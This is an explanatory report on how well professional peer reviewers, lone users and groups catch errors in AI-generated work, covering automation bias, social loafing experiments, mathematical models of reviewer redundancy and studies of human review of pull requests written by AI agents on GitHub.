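# Professional peer communities as a check on AI-generated work

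## What a peer check is, and what a single user misses

In peer checking, members of a profession review or correct work that an AI system drafted, or warn each other about it. By 2026, AI systems write computer code, encyclopedia text, medical visit notes, lesson plans and mathematical proofs, and they read breast scans. The person who asked for the work usually reads it before using it but misses some of the errors, which colleagues are meant to catch. Whether they do depends on what they look at, how much time they have, and whether they tend to miss the same things as the first reader.

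In this report, AI-generated work means a professional product that an AI system drafted wholly or mainly and that somebody puts forward for use. A peer community is a group of practitioners in one field, paid or unpaid, who review or correct each other's work in that field, or warn each other about it. Wikipedia's volunteer editors and a hospital's radiologists are both examples. The catch rate of a reviewer or group is the share of the errors present that they find. A false alarm is sound work that a reviewer rejects or flags as wrong.

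Communities check work in three ways. In review before release, a colleague has to approve the work before anyone relies on it. On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, a contributor proposes a change, called a pull request, and a maintainer, who decides what enters the project, merges or refuses it. In patrol after release, the work goes live at once and colleagues then look for faults, as Wikipedia's editors do, so an error does harm until somebody notices it. Pooled warnings deal with faults that recur. For example, somebody who notices that a particular tool invents references tells everyone else who uses it. A warning can help every later reader catch more errors, including a single user who has no reviewer, though it corrects nothing by itself.

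### Automation bias

The worry about the single user is older than present AI systems. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who described automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting errors into omission errors, in which people fail to act because the machine did not alert them, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong direction from it. A radiologist makes an omission error by passing over a tumour that the software left unmarked, and a commission error by recalling a healthy patient because the software marked a harmless shadow.

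An earlier experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both. Participants prescribed drugs on a computer that gave correct alerts, incorrect alerts or, in a control condition, none. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the alert software failed to flag a bad prescription, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in the control condition, presumably because they assumed that a prescription without an alert was safe.

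Omission errors are hard to measure, and some studies leave them out. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared American military cadets with the general public, could count only commission errors, because respondents had no chance to correct anything before they saw the AI's advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI.

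### Two studies of people working alone

Two experiments published in 2026 gave different results on how well a lone user catches an AI system's mistakes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) report the discouraging result in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 adults in Germany and Austria whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high. All had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, and none was a dealer. Each participant judged 16 real listings, with photographs, specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. Three automotive experts determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time. One group of 60 saw only the overall verdict. The other groups also saw a written explanation, the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, or both.

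When the AI's advice was wrong, people who saw the plain verdict overrode it in 43.8% of cases, compared with 35.4% for those who saw the fullest display. Across all groups, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. Overriding the AI therefore introduced an error more than twice as often as it removed one.

That is partly because three quarters of the advice was right, so there was more right advice to reject. But people were also weak at telling right advice from wrong. Given the plain verdict, they overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice and about 32% of the right advice. The fuller display lowered both figures. Accuracy still rose, from 61.8% to 66.9%, because people were following mostly correct advice more often. Someone who always agreed with the AI would have scored 75%.

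The same experiment also bears on groups of reviewers. Participants overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time when the display showed that the photograph verdict and the specification verdict agreed, and 37.5% of the time when it hid the two verdicts. Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted. Participants seem to have counted the verdicts as two opinions, although both came from the same model.

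An experiment with law students had a more encouraging result. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. In debt cases, court staff must first check the plaintiff's papers against a list of legal requirements. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, taking up to ten minutes per case to decide whether the papers met seven requirements. The assistant recommended an answer and cited the lines or tables in the case file that the answer was based on.

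Assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They also caught most of the AI's mistakes, though Worledge and colleagues report this separately for each requirement and give no overall percentage. Assisted students still over-relied on the AI at times, accepting some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students judged correctly.

The figures on defects rest on few cases. The researchers compared 204 case reviews from each group. The requirement with the most defects, the date of the last payment, had 32, and two requirements had none. Assisted students found 94% of the mismatches between the amount requested and the original complaint, compared with 61% for unaided students. They found 63% of the defects in debtors' addresses, compared with 68% for unaided students, a difference of one case. False alarms about the payment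 date were less common among assisted students, with 57% of their rejections justified, compared with 41% for unaided students.

It is not certain why the two results differ, but the most likely reason is that the law students had something to check the AI's claims against. A case file ran to about 55 pages, and the assistant pointed to the relevant line, so a student could read it and see whether the claim held. The explanations given to the car buyers described how the AI had reached its opinion but added no evidence about the car, which is also how Mishra and colleagues explain their result. But the students also had training and a better adviser, which was right on 87% to 98% of cases depending on the requirement. And the car study had no group working without AI, so participants may have made some of the same errors without it.

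### What a second and third reviewer add

Suppose each reviewer catches a share p of the errors, and suppose that one reviewer's missing an error makes it no likelier that another will miss it. One reviewer misses a share 1 − p. The share that all n reviewers miss is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the group catches

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.6, three reviewers all miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the errors and together catch 93.6%. That is an attractive return on three mediocre readers. (The 0.6 is only for illustration. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) puts the mean catch rate of software inspections at 34%, with results from 8.5% to 92.7%. At 34%, three independent reviewers would catch about 71%.)

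If 20% of the errors are invisible to everyone and each reviewer catches 75% of the rest, each reviewer still catches 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of all errors. Testing the reviewers one at a time would show no difference from the first case, but three of them together catch only 78.75%.

| Reviewers | Caught if misses are independent | Caught if 20% of errors are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
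| 2 | 84% | 75% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 78.75% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 79.9% |

The right-hand column never passes 80%, however many people join, because the remaining fifth of errors fall in a shared blind spot, where all reviewers tend to miss them for the same reason. Independent review, in which people form a judgment before seeing what other reviewers or the AI concluded, usefully stops reviewers from copying each other. But it doesn't remove the shared blind spot, since the reviewers in the right-hand column already work separately and still miss these errors.

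Even a partial blind spot makes a second check less effective. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proves the general case. If each fault has its own probability of escaping a check, the average share of faults left after one pass is the mean of those probabilities. After a second pass of the same check, it is the mean of their squares, which equals the square of the mean plus the variance. In the example above, the mean is 0.4 and the variance is 0.09, so two reviewers miss 0.16 + 0.09 = 25% of the errors instead of 16%. The simple formula is exact only if every fault is equally hard to find; otherwise it overstates the benefit of repeating a check.

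They illustrated this with an experiment on two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. They used results from 27 computer science students who checked the code by reading it and 36 who tested what the program did. The average checker missed 42.6% of the faults and the average tester 48.3%. From the miss rates for each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two checkers would leave 24.4% undetected, compared with about 18% if their misses were independent. A checker and a tester would leave 18.9%, even though testers did worse alone, because testers tended to find what checkers overlooked. For a peer community, this suggests that a colleague who checks in a different way may be more useful than another good one who checks in the same way. Pooled warnings are also particularly useful, since telling reviewers where to look can help them find errors they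 would otherwise miss.

### The errors nobody counts

A community can't tell which column of the table describes it without counting the errors that everyone missed. Field records seldom include these errors, because they list refused changes, reverted edits and corrected notes, and an error that nobody noticed leaves no entry. A hundred catches might be out of 110 errors or out of a thousand, and catches may rise because reviewers have improved or because there is more bad work.

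Counting only the misses is no better. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) examined 100 fabricated citations that the AI-detection company GPTZero had found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. These misses don't establish that the reviewers shared a blind spot, because nobody knows how many fabricated citations reviewers caught in other submissions. Even independent and careful reviewers miss a few errors, and these add up across more than 5,000 accepted papers. Still, the pattern looks very much like a shared blind spot, and Ansari offers a plausible explanation that a reader who doesn't look up a fabricated reference will accept it if the title fits and the names are familiar.

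Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a proper count in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They searched bibliographic databases for the references of some 2.5 million papers, and used the rise in untraceable references since AI writing tools arrived to measure invented citations. They also obtained 30,981 manuscripts rejected by the moderators of arXiv, a site for papers not yet reviewed by a journal. Using both sets of papers, they estimated that 78.8% of non-existent citations passed moderation. They then traced 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented citations remained after journal review.

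arXiv's moderators do not set out to audit reference lists, so the first figure shows what the process lets through and says little about how well people look when they try. The count was possible at all because a reference either exists or does not, and an index can settle it. No comparable index exists for a sentence in a clinical note, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

A fair test of a peer check therefore starts with known errors, which are either planted by researchers or identified by experts independent of the reviewers. In an old example from medical publishing, researchers inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The 607 reviewers found 2.6 of the nine on average, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*; *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages from 2.58 to 3.0 for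 the separate papers. Reviewers thus caught roughly 30% of the errors. An average does not show whether all the reviewers missed the same errors, so a test of group checking also has to record which errors each reviewer found.

The test has to measure the group's gain against a single user who handles the same work with the same AI system. It also has to count false alarms, because adding reviewers increases these too. If each of three reviewers independently objects to 10% of sound work, and one objection is enough to block it, the group blocks 27.1% of sound work. The test has to count hours as well, because three reviewers take about three times as many as one, and the fair comparison may be one person with three times as long. Time also affects the review load, which is the amount of work awaiting review relative to the time reviewers have for it.

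Finally, the reviewers have to work as a group during the test. The formula takes p as fixed, but people may put in less effort when others share the task, which psychologists call social loafing. If that happens, three reviewers who each catch 60% alone will each catch less than 60% together.

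## Laboratory experiments on people who share the checking of a machine

Psychologists have found that people put less effort into shared work, known as social loafing, in mental tasks as well as in physical ones such as pulling a rope. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a 1989 experiment in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for a common object as they did alone. They also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes. But people sometimes work harder in company, particularly on simple, well-practised tasks or when they have to make up for a weak partner. So experiments are needed to find out whether two people catch more of a machine's errors than one.

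### Pairs watching an automated system

Skitka, a psychologist, tested 144 students on a simple flight simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. The task was to steer with a joystick, watch gauges and a map, and press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. An automated aid announced most of these events, but it failed to announce six and gave six wrong instructions. Skitka told the students beforehand that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always right. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch and solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

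On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either count. If two people each independently missed 31% of the unannounced events, both would miss only about 10% of them, or 0.6 of the six.

Another of Skitka's experiments, with 80 students working alone, puts the pairs' result in perspective. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of six unannounced events, and students who had never had an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. For those events, taking the aid away did far more good than adding a colleague. (The aid was still worth having overall, because students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.)

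Training reduced only one kind of error, following wrong instructions. Students who learned about automation bias and how to guard against it followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each one on the screen made a significant difference. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the published version of the study, reports the same result. Training probably helped only with wrong instructions because they gave people something to check, whereas nothing prompted people to look for events that the aid failed to announce.

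NASA ran a parallel study with pilots, who also made these errors when working in pairs. But that study had no pilots working alone, so it can't show whether a second pilot helps.

Skitka counted errors and did not measure effort, so the students in pairs may have made less effort or may have overlooked the same events. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured the checking itself in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). At a technical university in Berlin, 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated control room in a chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to supervise an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis, they had to click on two readings. Half believed they alone were responsible for this task. The others believed they shared it with a partner at the next workstation, whose checks they could not see, and that only the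 team's result counted.

Over 144 diagnoses, people working alone made 112 full checks on average, and people with a partner made 85, about 25% fewer. Together, the two partners covered 125 diagnoses. Two people checking at the solo rate and choosing independently what to check would have covered about 137. The pairs' lead over people working alone was largest in the first few minutes and then nearly vanished, as people working alone checked slightly more over time and people with partners checked slightly less.

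The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, but the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The automated system never failed, so the experiment measured how much participants checked it but not whether they would catch a failure.

Cymek followed this up with two experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), in which adding a second checker did fail to help when partners expected only a team evaluation. These partners each made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even combined they did no better than one person. Expecting individual feedback after the experiment restored the benefit of a second checker in pairs doing the same task. Each partner then checked about as much as someone working alone and found about as many failures, and the pairs did better than individuals.

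### How much loafing cancels the gain

Two independent checkers who each catch 60% of errors catch 84% together. If both loaf, so that each catches only a share q, the pair catches 1 − (1 − q)². The pair is no better than one diligent person when this equals 60%:

(1 − q)² = 0.4, so q = 1 − √0.4 ≈ 0.37.

Each person's catch rate therefore has to fall from 60% to about 37%, a drop of roughly 39%, before the second checker adds nothing. The better people are alone, the less loafing it takes:

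| Caught by one person alone | Each partner's catch rate at break-even | Drop from the solo rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 46% |
| 60% | 37% | 39% |
| 90% | 68% | 24% |
| 99% | 90% | 9% |

If each partner catches 25% fewer failures than they would alone, as in the 2018 experiments, a pair does no better than one person who catches about 89% of failures. When one person alone would catch less than that, the pair should still catch more, provided the partners don't miss the same failures.

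In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied similar reasoning to larger groups and warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. Cymek and colleagues summarise the calculation: if each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%, a crew of two or three is still more reliable than one person, but larger crews get worse and eventually become less reliable than a single operator.

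The checker who catches 60% when working alone shows how this can happen. If each new colleague lowers everyone's catch rate by 15 percentage points, two people catch 45% each and 70% together. Three catch 30% each and 66% together, and four catch 15% each and 48% together, which is worse than one person alone. But if each new colleague instead lowers everyone's current rate by 15%, the group's total rises to about 85% with five people and then declines slowly. The experiments described here used only pairs, so they can't show which pattern is more realistic.

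### Checking after somebody else

Colleagues often check work one after the other, and the second may see what the first marked. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested this arrangement with a robot as the first inspector. They asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. One group worked alone. The other group saw marks that they believed a robot arm had made when it inspected the boards. The robot's inspection was staged, and the researchers had placed the marks themselves. All the marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter five defects had no mark.

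People working alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.30. The two groups spent about the same time on each picture and uncovered about the same area of it with the mouse, and both said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the second group searched as much of each picture but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a record showing that a reviewer opened every file and spent a normal amount of time on it is weak evidence of how well the reviewer read.

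This evidence is fairly weak. The difference is about one defect per person, and the test statistic (Z = −1.83) would miss the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test. No group worked after a human inspector, so the experiment can't separate loafing from automation bias. The robot also helped a great deal overall. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, so a student who left its marks in place and found 3.3 of the other five ended up with about 98% of them, compared with about 80% for students working alone.

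Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, got a much better result for pairs. Participants searched 320 noisy images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E among similar letters. In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspector did not see the first one's marks, and neither inspector loafed. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the roughly 64% expected of two independent inspectors. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per session compared with 1.6, and between them spent almost twice as long on each image. One person taking twice as long might therefore have gained some of the same advantage.

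In a second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were correct until the last quarter, when there were none. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, who knew that a colleague would see their marks. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, not significantly different from either. In the last quarter, pairs found 67% of the targets and individuals 36%. Second inspectors may have loafed somewhat, but not nearly enough to cancel the gain from working in pairs.

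Partners can loaf even when they can't see each other's checks, as they did in the 2016 control room. Cymek also describes a pair of earlier experiments in which seeing a partner's results made a difference. People checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks, and the second checker did much less checking after seeing the results of a very reliable first checker, but not when those results were hidden.

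A better explanation may be how necessary a second person seems. One diligent person could have checked nearly every diagnosis in the control room, and there was never a failure to find. In the letter search, individuals missed more than half the targets. An older study that Cymek cites also fits. People who proofread a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but not when the colleague was less reliable. If this is right, reviewers are most likely to ease off when the work they receive is usually good.

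### Committees with AI help

Even people who don't loaf can make the same mistakes. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much these shared mistakes harm a group's performance when its members have help from AI. At a teaching hospital in China, 336 medical trainees, all novices at reading scans, took a short course and then judged whether 30 chest scans showed cancer. The researchers randomly assigned them to get AI help during the course, during the diagnosis, during both or during neither. The AI classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

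The trainees worked individually. The researchers then formed simulated committees of three from each group and took the majority verdict on every scan. For comparison, they calculated how often the majority would be right if the members' errors were independent. If each member is right with probability p, at least two of the three are right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The dependence penalty is this benchmark minus the committee's actual accuracy. A positive penalty means members tended to be wrong about the same scans. The benchmark uses each member's own accuracy, both in the table and in the study.

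| AI help | One trainee | Committee of three | If errors were independent | Dependence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 points |
| During the course only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 points |
| During diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 points |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 points |

Without AI, committees gained 2.7 points over a single trainee, about a third of the 7.8 points they would have gained if their errors had been independent. The trainees never conferred, so the shortfall probably arose because some scans were hard for everyone. Learning from the AI made individual trainees more accurate but also made their errors more alike.

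Surprisingly, help during the diagnosis had the opposite effect, even though everybody saw the same AI's opinion and could have copied its five mistakes. They mostly didn't copy them. Trainees who had the AI only during the diagnosis disagreed with it 67% of the time when it was wrong and 23% of the time when it was right, which is far better judgment than the used-car buyers showed in Mishra and colleagues' experiment. The AI probably corrected many of the errors that trainees shared without adding many new ones. A less accurate AI, or one whose mistakes were harder to see, might well have increased the penalty.

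Two AI systems can mislead people by agreeing on a wrong answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in 24 tournament games. For one type of question, each team chose its own answer, saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Teams were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% after seeing the AI answers. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one from an AI in only 1.7% of cases, but that figure rose above 10% when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

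An AI's agreement could also keep a team from correcting a wrong answer. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% overall. Part of that gap arose because teams changed their answers less often whenever the two AIs disagreed.

These are observations from real games, and a question that misleads two AIs may also be one on which people are easily swayed. Still, it is sensible to be cautious when AI systems agree, because many of the competing systems used language models from the same few companies, so two of them could make the same mistake.

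### Separate judgments and a tiebreaker

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined a form of independent review called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. When there are only two possible answers, the outcome is the same as a majority vote among two people and an AI, but the second person works only on disputed cases.

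If people are right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent, the design is right with probability

ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong but the first person and the tiebreaker are right. The third covers cases where the first person is wrong but the AI and the tiebreaker are right. With h = 0.75 and a = 0.80, the total is 86.25%, which is higher than the accuracy of one person or the AI alone.

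Berger and colleagues tested the design on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy, faked videos and news headlines. They combined the AI's answers with those of people who had worked without AI, trying every possible pair of people. In all ten datasets, the combined answers were more accurate than those of people who had seen the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Between 22% and 49% of cases needed a tiebreaker.

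The design did better because people who receive advice tend to keep their first opinion. When the AI was right and a person had first disagreed with it, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. Tiebreakers, who had no earlier answer of their own, sided with the correct AI 71% of the time.

But the design was worse at catching the AI's own mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people who received its advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time. Cases that mislead an AI often seem to mislead people as well. Overall, the design was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, the design is more accurate on average as long as the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. In these datasets the AI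 was right 77% of the time. A community mainly concerned with stopping an AI's rare but serious errors might still prefer advice.

The design also depends on people being competent. In one dataset, participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the AI was right 87% of the time. By the formula, the design would be right about 70% of the time there, well below the AI alone. On the same dataset, showing people the AI's advice with an explanation beat the tiebreaker design for three of the seven forms of explanation tested. People did better in this design than with AI advice when their tiebreaker was of average or high skill, and slightly worse when the tiebreaker was weak. It therefore makes sense to have junior staff give the first judgment and save senior colleagues for the disputes.

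### How far this applies to professionals

Most participants in the shared-checking experiments were students who had learned the task that day and had no professional reputation to protect. Professionals have more skill and more to lose, which might reduce loafing. But participants in a laboratory know they are being studied, and Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suspect that this makes them loaf less than people do at work. A session of an hour or two also can't show what happens after months of checking a system that is nearly always right. There is less evidence from experienced people. The NASA pilots made the same kinds of error as the students, but that doesn't show how much experienced people loaf.

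The finding about individual feedback may be the hardest to apply to professional review. Many reviewers sign their approvals, so they are identifiable, but few ever receive a list of what they missed. Participants in the 2018 experiments expected to learn how well they had done, which was possible because the experimenter knew where every failure was.

Simulated panels have a different weakness. The people whose answers Berger and colleagues combined did not know they were part of a panel, so they had no reason to loaf. In a real panel, the first person would know that an AI and perhaps a colleague would also judge the case, and the tiebreaker would know that the case was in dispute. The benefit also seems to be smaller for more skilled people. Compared with AI advice, the design added 8 percentage points for the weakest third of participants and 1.9 for the strongest. It still helped trained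 specialists, including dermatologists looking for skin cancer.

It also requires a question that a person and an AI can each answer separately, such as whether a scan shows cancer. Much AI-generated work is a long draft with many possible errors and no single right version. To judge a program or a visit note in this way, a colleague would have to write one without seeing the AI's, which would use up much of the time the AI had saved.

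## Pull requests written by AI agents on GitHub

Code is easier to check than most long drafts in one respect, because a computer can run it. A contributor on GitHub makes a change in a personal copy of a project and opens a pull request, which shows the lines added and removed along with a description of the change. The pull request often refers to an issue, which is a bug report or request that somebody posted earlier. An automated service then builds the program and runs the project's tests, which show whether the change breaks anything the tests cover.

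Next, reviewers read the change, comment on particular lines and ask for corrections. The contributor revises the code and the tests run again, which can take several rounds. A maintainer then either merges the change, usually after a reviewer has approved it, or closes the pull request. Some projects leave time for late objections. Apache DataFusion, a database query engine, keeps major changes open for 24 hours after approval.

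An AI coding agent is a program built on a language model that can now read a project, edit its files, run the tests and open a pull request, with varying amounts of human direction. Other agents review the code and comment on it. A change can therefore go from submission to approval with people reading very little of it.

### The "many eyes" claim

In the late 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond gave the best-known argument for trusting open-source software: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He reasoned that because anyone can read the code, somebody will notice each bug and somebody will know how to fix it. The formula for independent reviewers supports this, since if each reader catches 34% of the errors, the average for software inspections, ten readers catch about 98%. But people don't necessarily read code just because they can, and social loafing may lead each of them to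 leave the job to others.

Before AI, code review exposed bugs and also code that worked but would be hard to maintain, according to studies cited in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarises other research that linked participation in review to the later quality of the software. That research also found that review spread knowledge of the code within a team, and that the size of a change affected how well reviewers spotted defects. Review depended on the attention of a few people, which was scarce even then.

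### Who reads what agents write

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted the reviews of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub, and from repositories that at least 100 users had starred.

| Who left a recorded review | Pull requests | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
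| Nobody | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| AI agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| Humans only | 1,316 | 3.9% |
| Humans and AI agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |

About 84% of the pull requests have no record of a human taking part in the review. This overstates how many went unread, because a maintainer may inspect a change and merge or close it without writing anything, and Duma and colleagues counted silent approvals as no review. The other 16% or so include pull requests on which a human wrote only "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so a recorded review wasn't necessarily a careful one. Of the human comments, 28% were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a failing test.

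In repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans, 69.9% of the agents' and 69.2% of the humans' had no recorded human participation. In the remaining repositories, the figure for agents' pull requests was about 90%. Much of the overall 84% therefore seems to reflect the habits of particular projects rather than people neglecting code because an AI wrote it.

Within the shared repositories, human and agent pull requests received different kinds of review. Humans reviewed 16.5% of other people's pull requests without an AI reviewer, but only 5.7% of agents' pull requests. Instructions to agents made up 26% of human comments on agents' work and under 2% of those on human work.

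More recent data suggest that projects have become more careful. Agarwal and colleagues studied only merged pull requests, using another public dataset. In mid-2025, over half of the merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human work, about 14%.

Human review is not always peer review, though. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, so no colleague checked for that developer's mistakes. The corresponding figure for human pull requests was 21.5%.

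Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code (cited in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*). The extra rounds could mean that the code had more faults, that reviewers were stricter or that agents misunderstood the comments. They don't show that reviewers caught a larger share of the errors.

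### Why the studies disagree

Researchers who study GitHub's public records disagree about whether maintainers accept pull requests more readily from agents or from people. One likely reason is that agents and people do different work. Suppose maintainers accept 90% of easy changes and 50% of hard ones, whoever wrote them. If 80% of the agents' changes are easy, their acceptance rate is 82%. If only 40% of the human changes are easy, the human rate is 66%. The agents' rate is higher even though maintainers treat both alike, and it would be lower in a sample where agents attempted a larger share of hard changes than people did.

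The share of agents' pull requests with no recorded review can depend on which repositories a study includes. In Duma and colleagues' data, it was 61% across all repositories and 29% in those that also had human pull requests.

Pooling results across agents also hides differences between them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that four of five agents received more comments per pull request than humans did, with the largest difference for Devin. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' work overall. Merging was faster on average for all five agents, but the difference was statistically significant only for Copilot and Codex, and small for both.

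Researchers must also decide who counts as a reviewer. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, agents' pull requests get more independent review than human ones if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. For a peer check, it makes more sense to count the developer as the author.

### What reviewers trust

Public records show little about how reviewers decide. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries for both of their October 2026 papers. Most respondents had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. The researchers asked the same people matching questions about human-written and AI-written work.

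Almost 65% of reviewers said they initially trusted AI-written code less. When reviewing human work, 78% considered the author's track record. Reviewers apparently still want to know which person is responsible for AI-written code, since 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who prompted the AI and only 32% considered the reputation of the AI tool.

They also reported wanting different evidence before approving a change:

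| Reviewers' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour are enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Reasoning through all critical cases themselves is enough | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change if one part remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve it and note the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Reviewers can reasonably rely less on tests when an agent wrote both the tests and the code. An agent that misunderstood the task can build the same misunderstanding into both, so the tests pass even though the code is wrong. Several respondents complained that AI-generated tests were superficial. Still, two thirds of respondents wanted tests to pass before they would start reading an AI-written pull request.

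A reviewer who works through the critical cases separately comes close to independent review. But this is the slowest way to check code, and 78% of respondents said the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

These answers are self-reports, and an experiment that Rahman and colleagues cite gives reason to doubt them. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a code revision, and varied whether the label named a human or an AI as its author. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Reviewers may intend to be stricter with AI-written code and still miss errors when it is hard to follow.

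### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Developers call low-quality work generated quickly with AI "AI slop". Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests whose titles or labels used such words. After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then stayed about level until the data ended in July. Two repositories accounted for 42% of the total.

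Contributors disclosed their use of AI at the outset in 13.9% of cases, and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. The 13.9% figure doesn't show how common disclosure is in general, because careful contributors may be both more likely to disclose and less likely to submit something that a maintainer calls slop. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found rules on AI use in 118 of 1,000 popular repositories. Of these 118, 51% required contributors to disclose AI help, 78% allowed such help and 74% required a human to oversee the work.

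Maintainers gave no reason for flagging or closing 439 of the 1,779 pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' table, about a quarter, although Raskin and colleagues write that this was true of most. Pull requests with no stated reason were still the largest category, but 339 of the 439 came from the two repositories with the most flagged work. Giving no reason saves maintainers time but leaves honest contributors with nothing to learn from.

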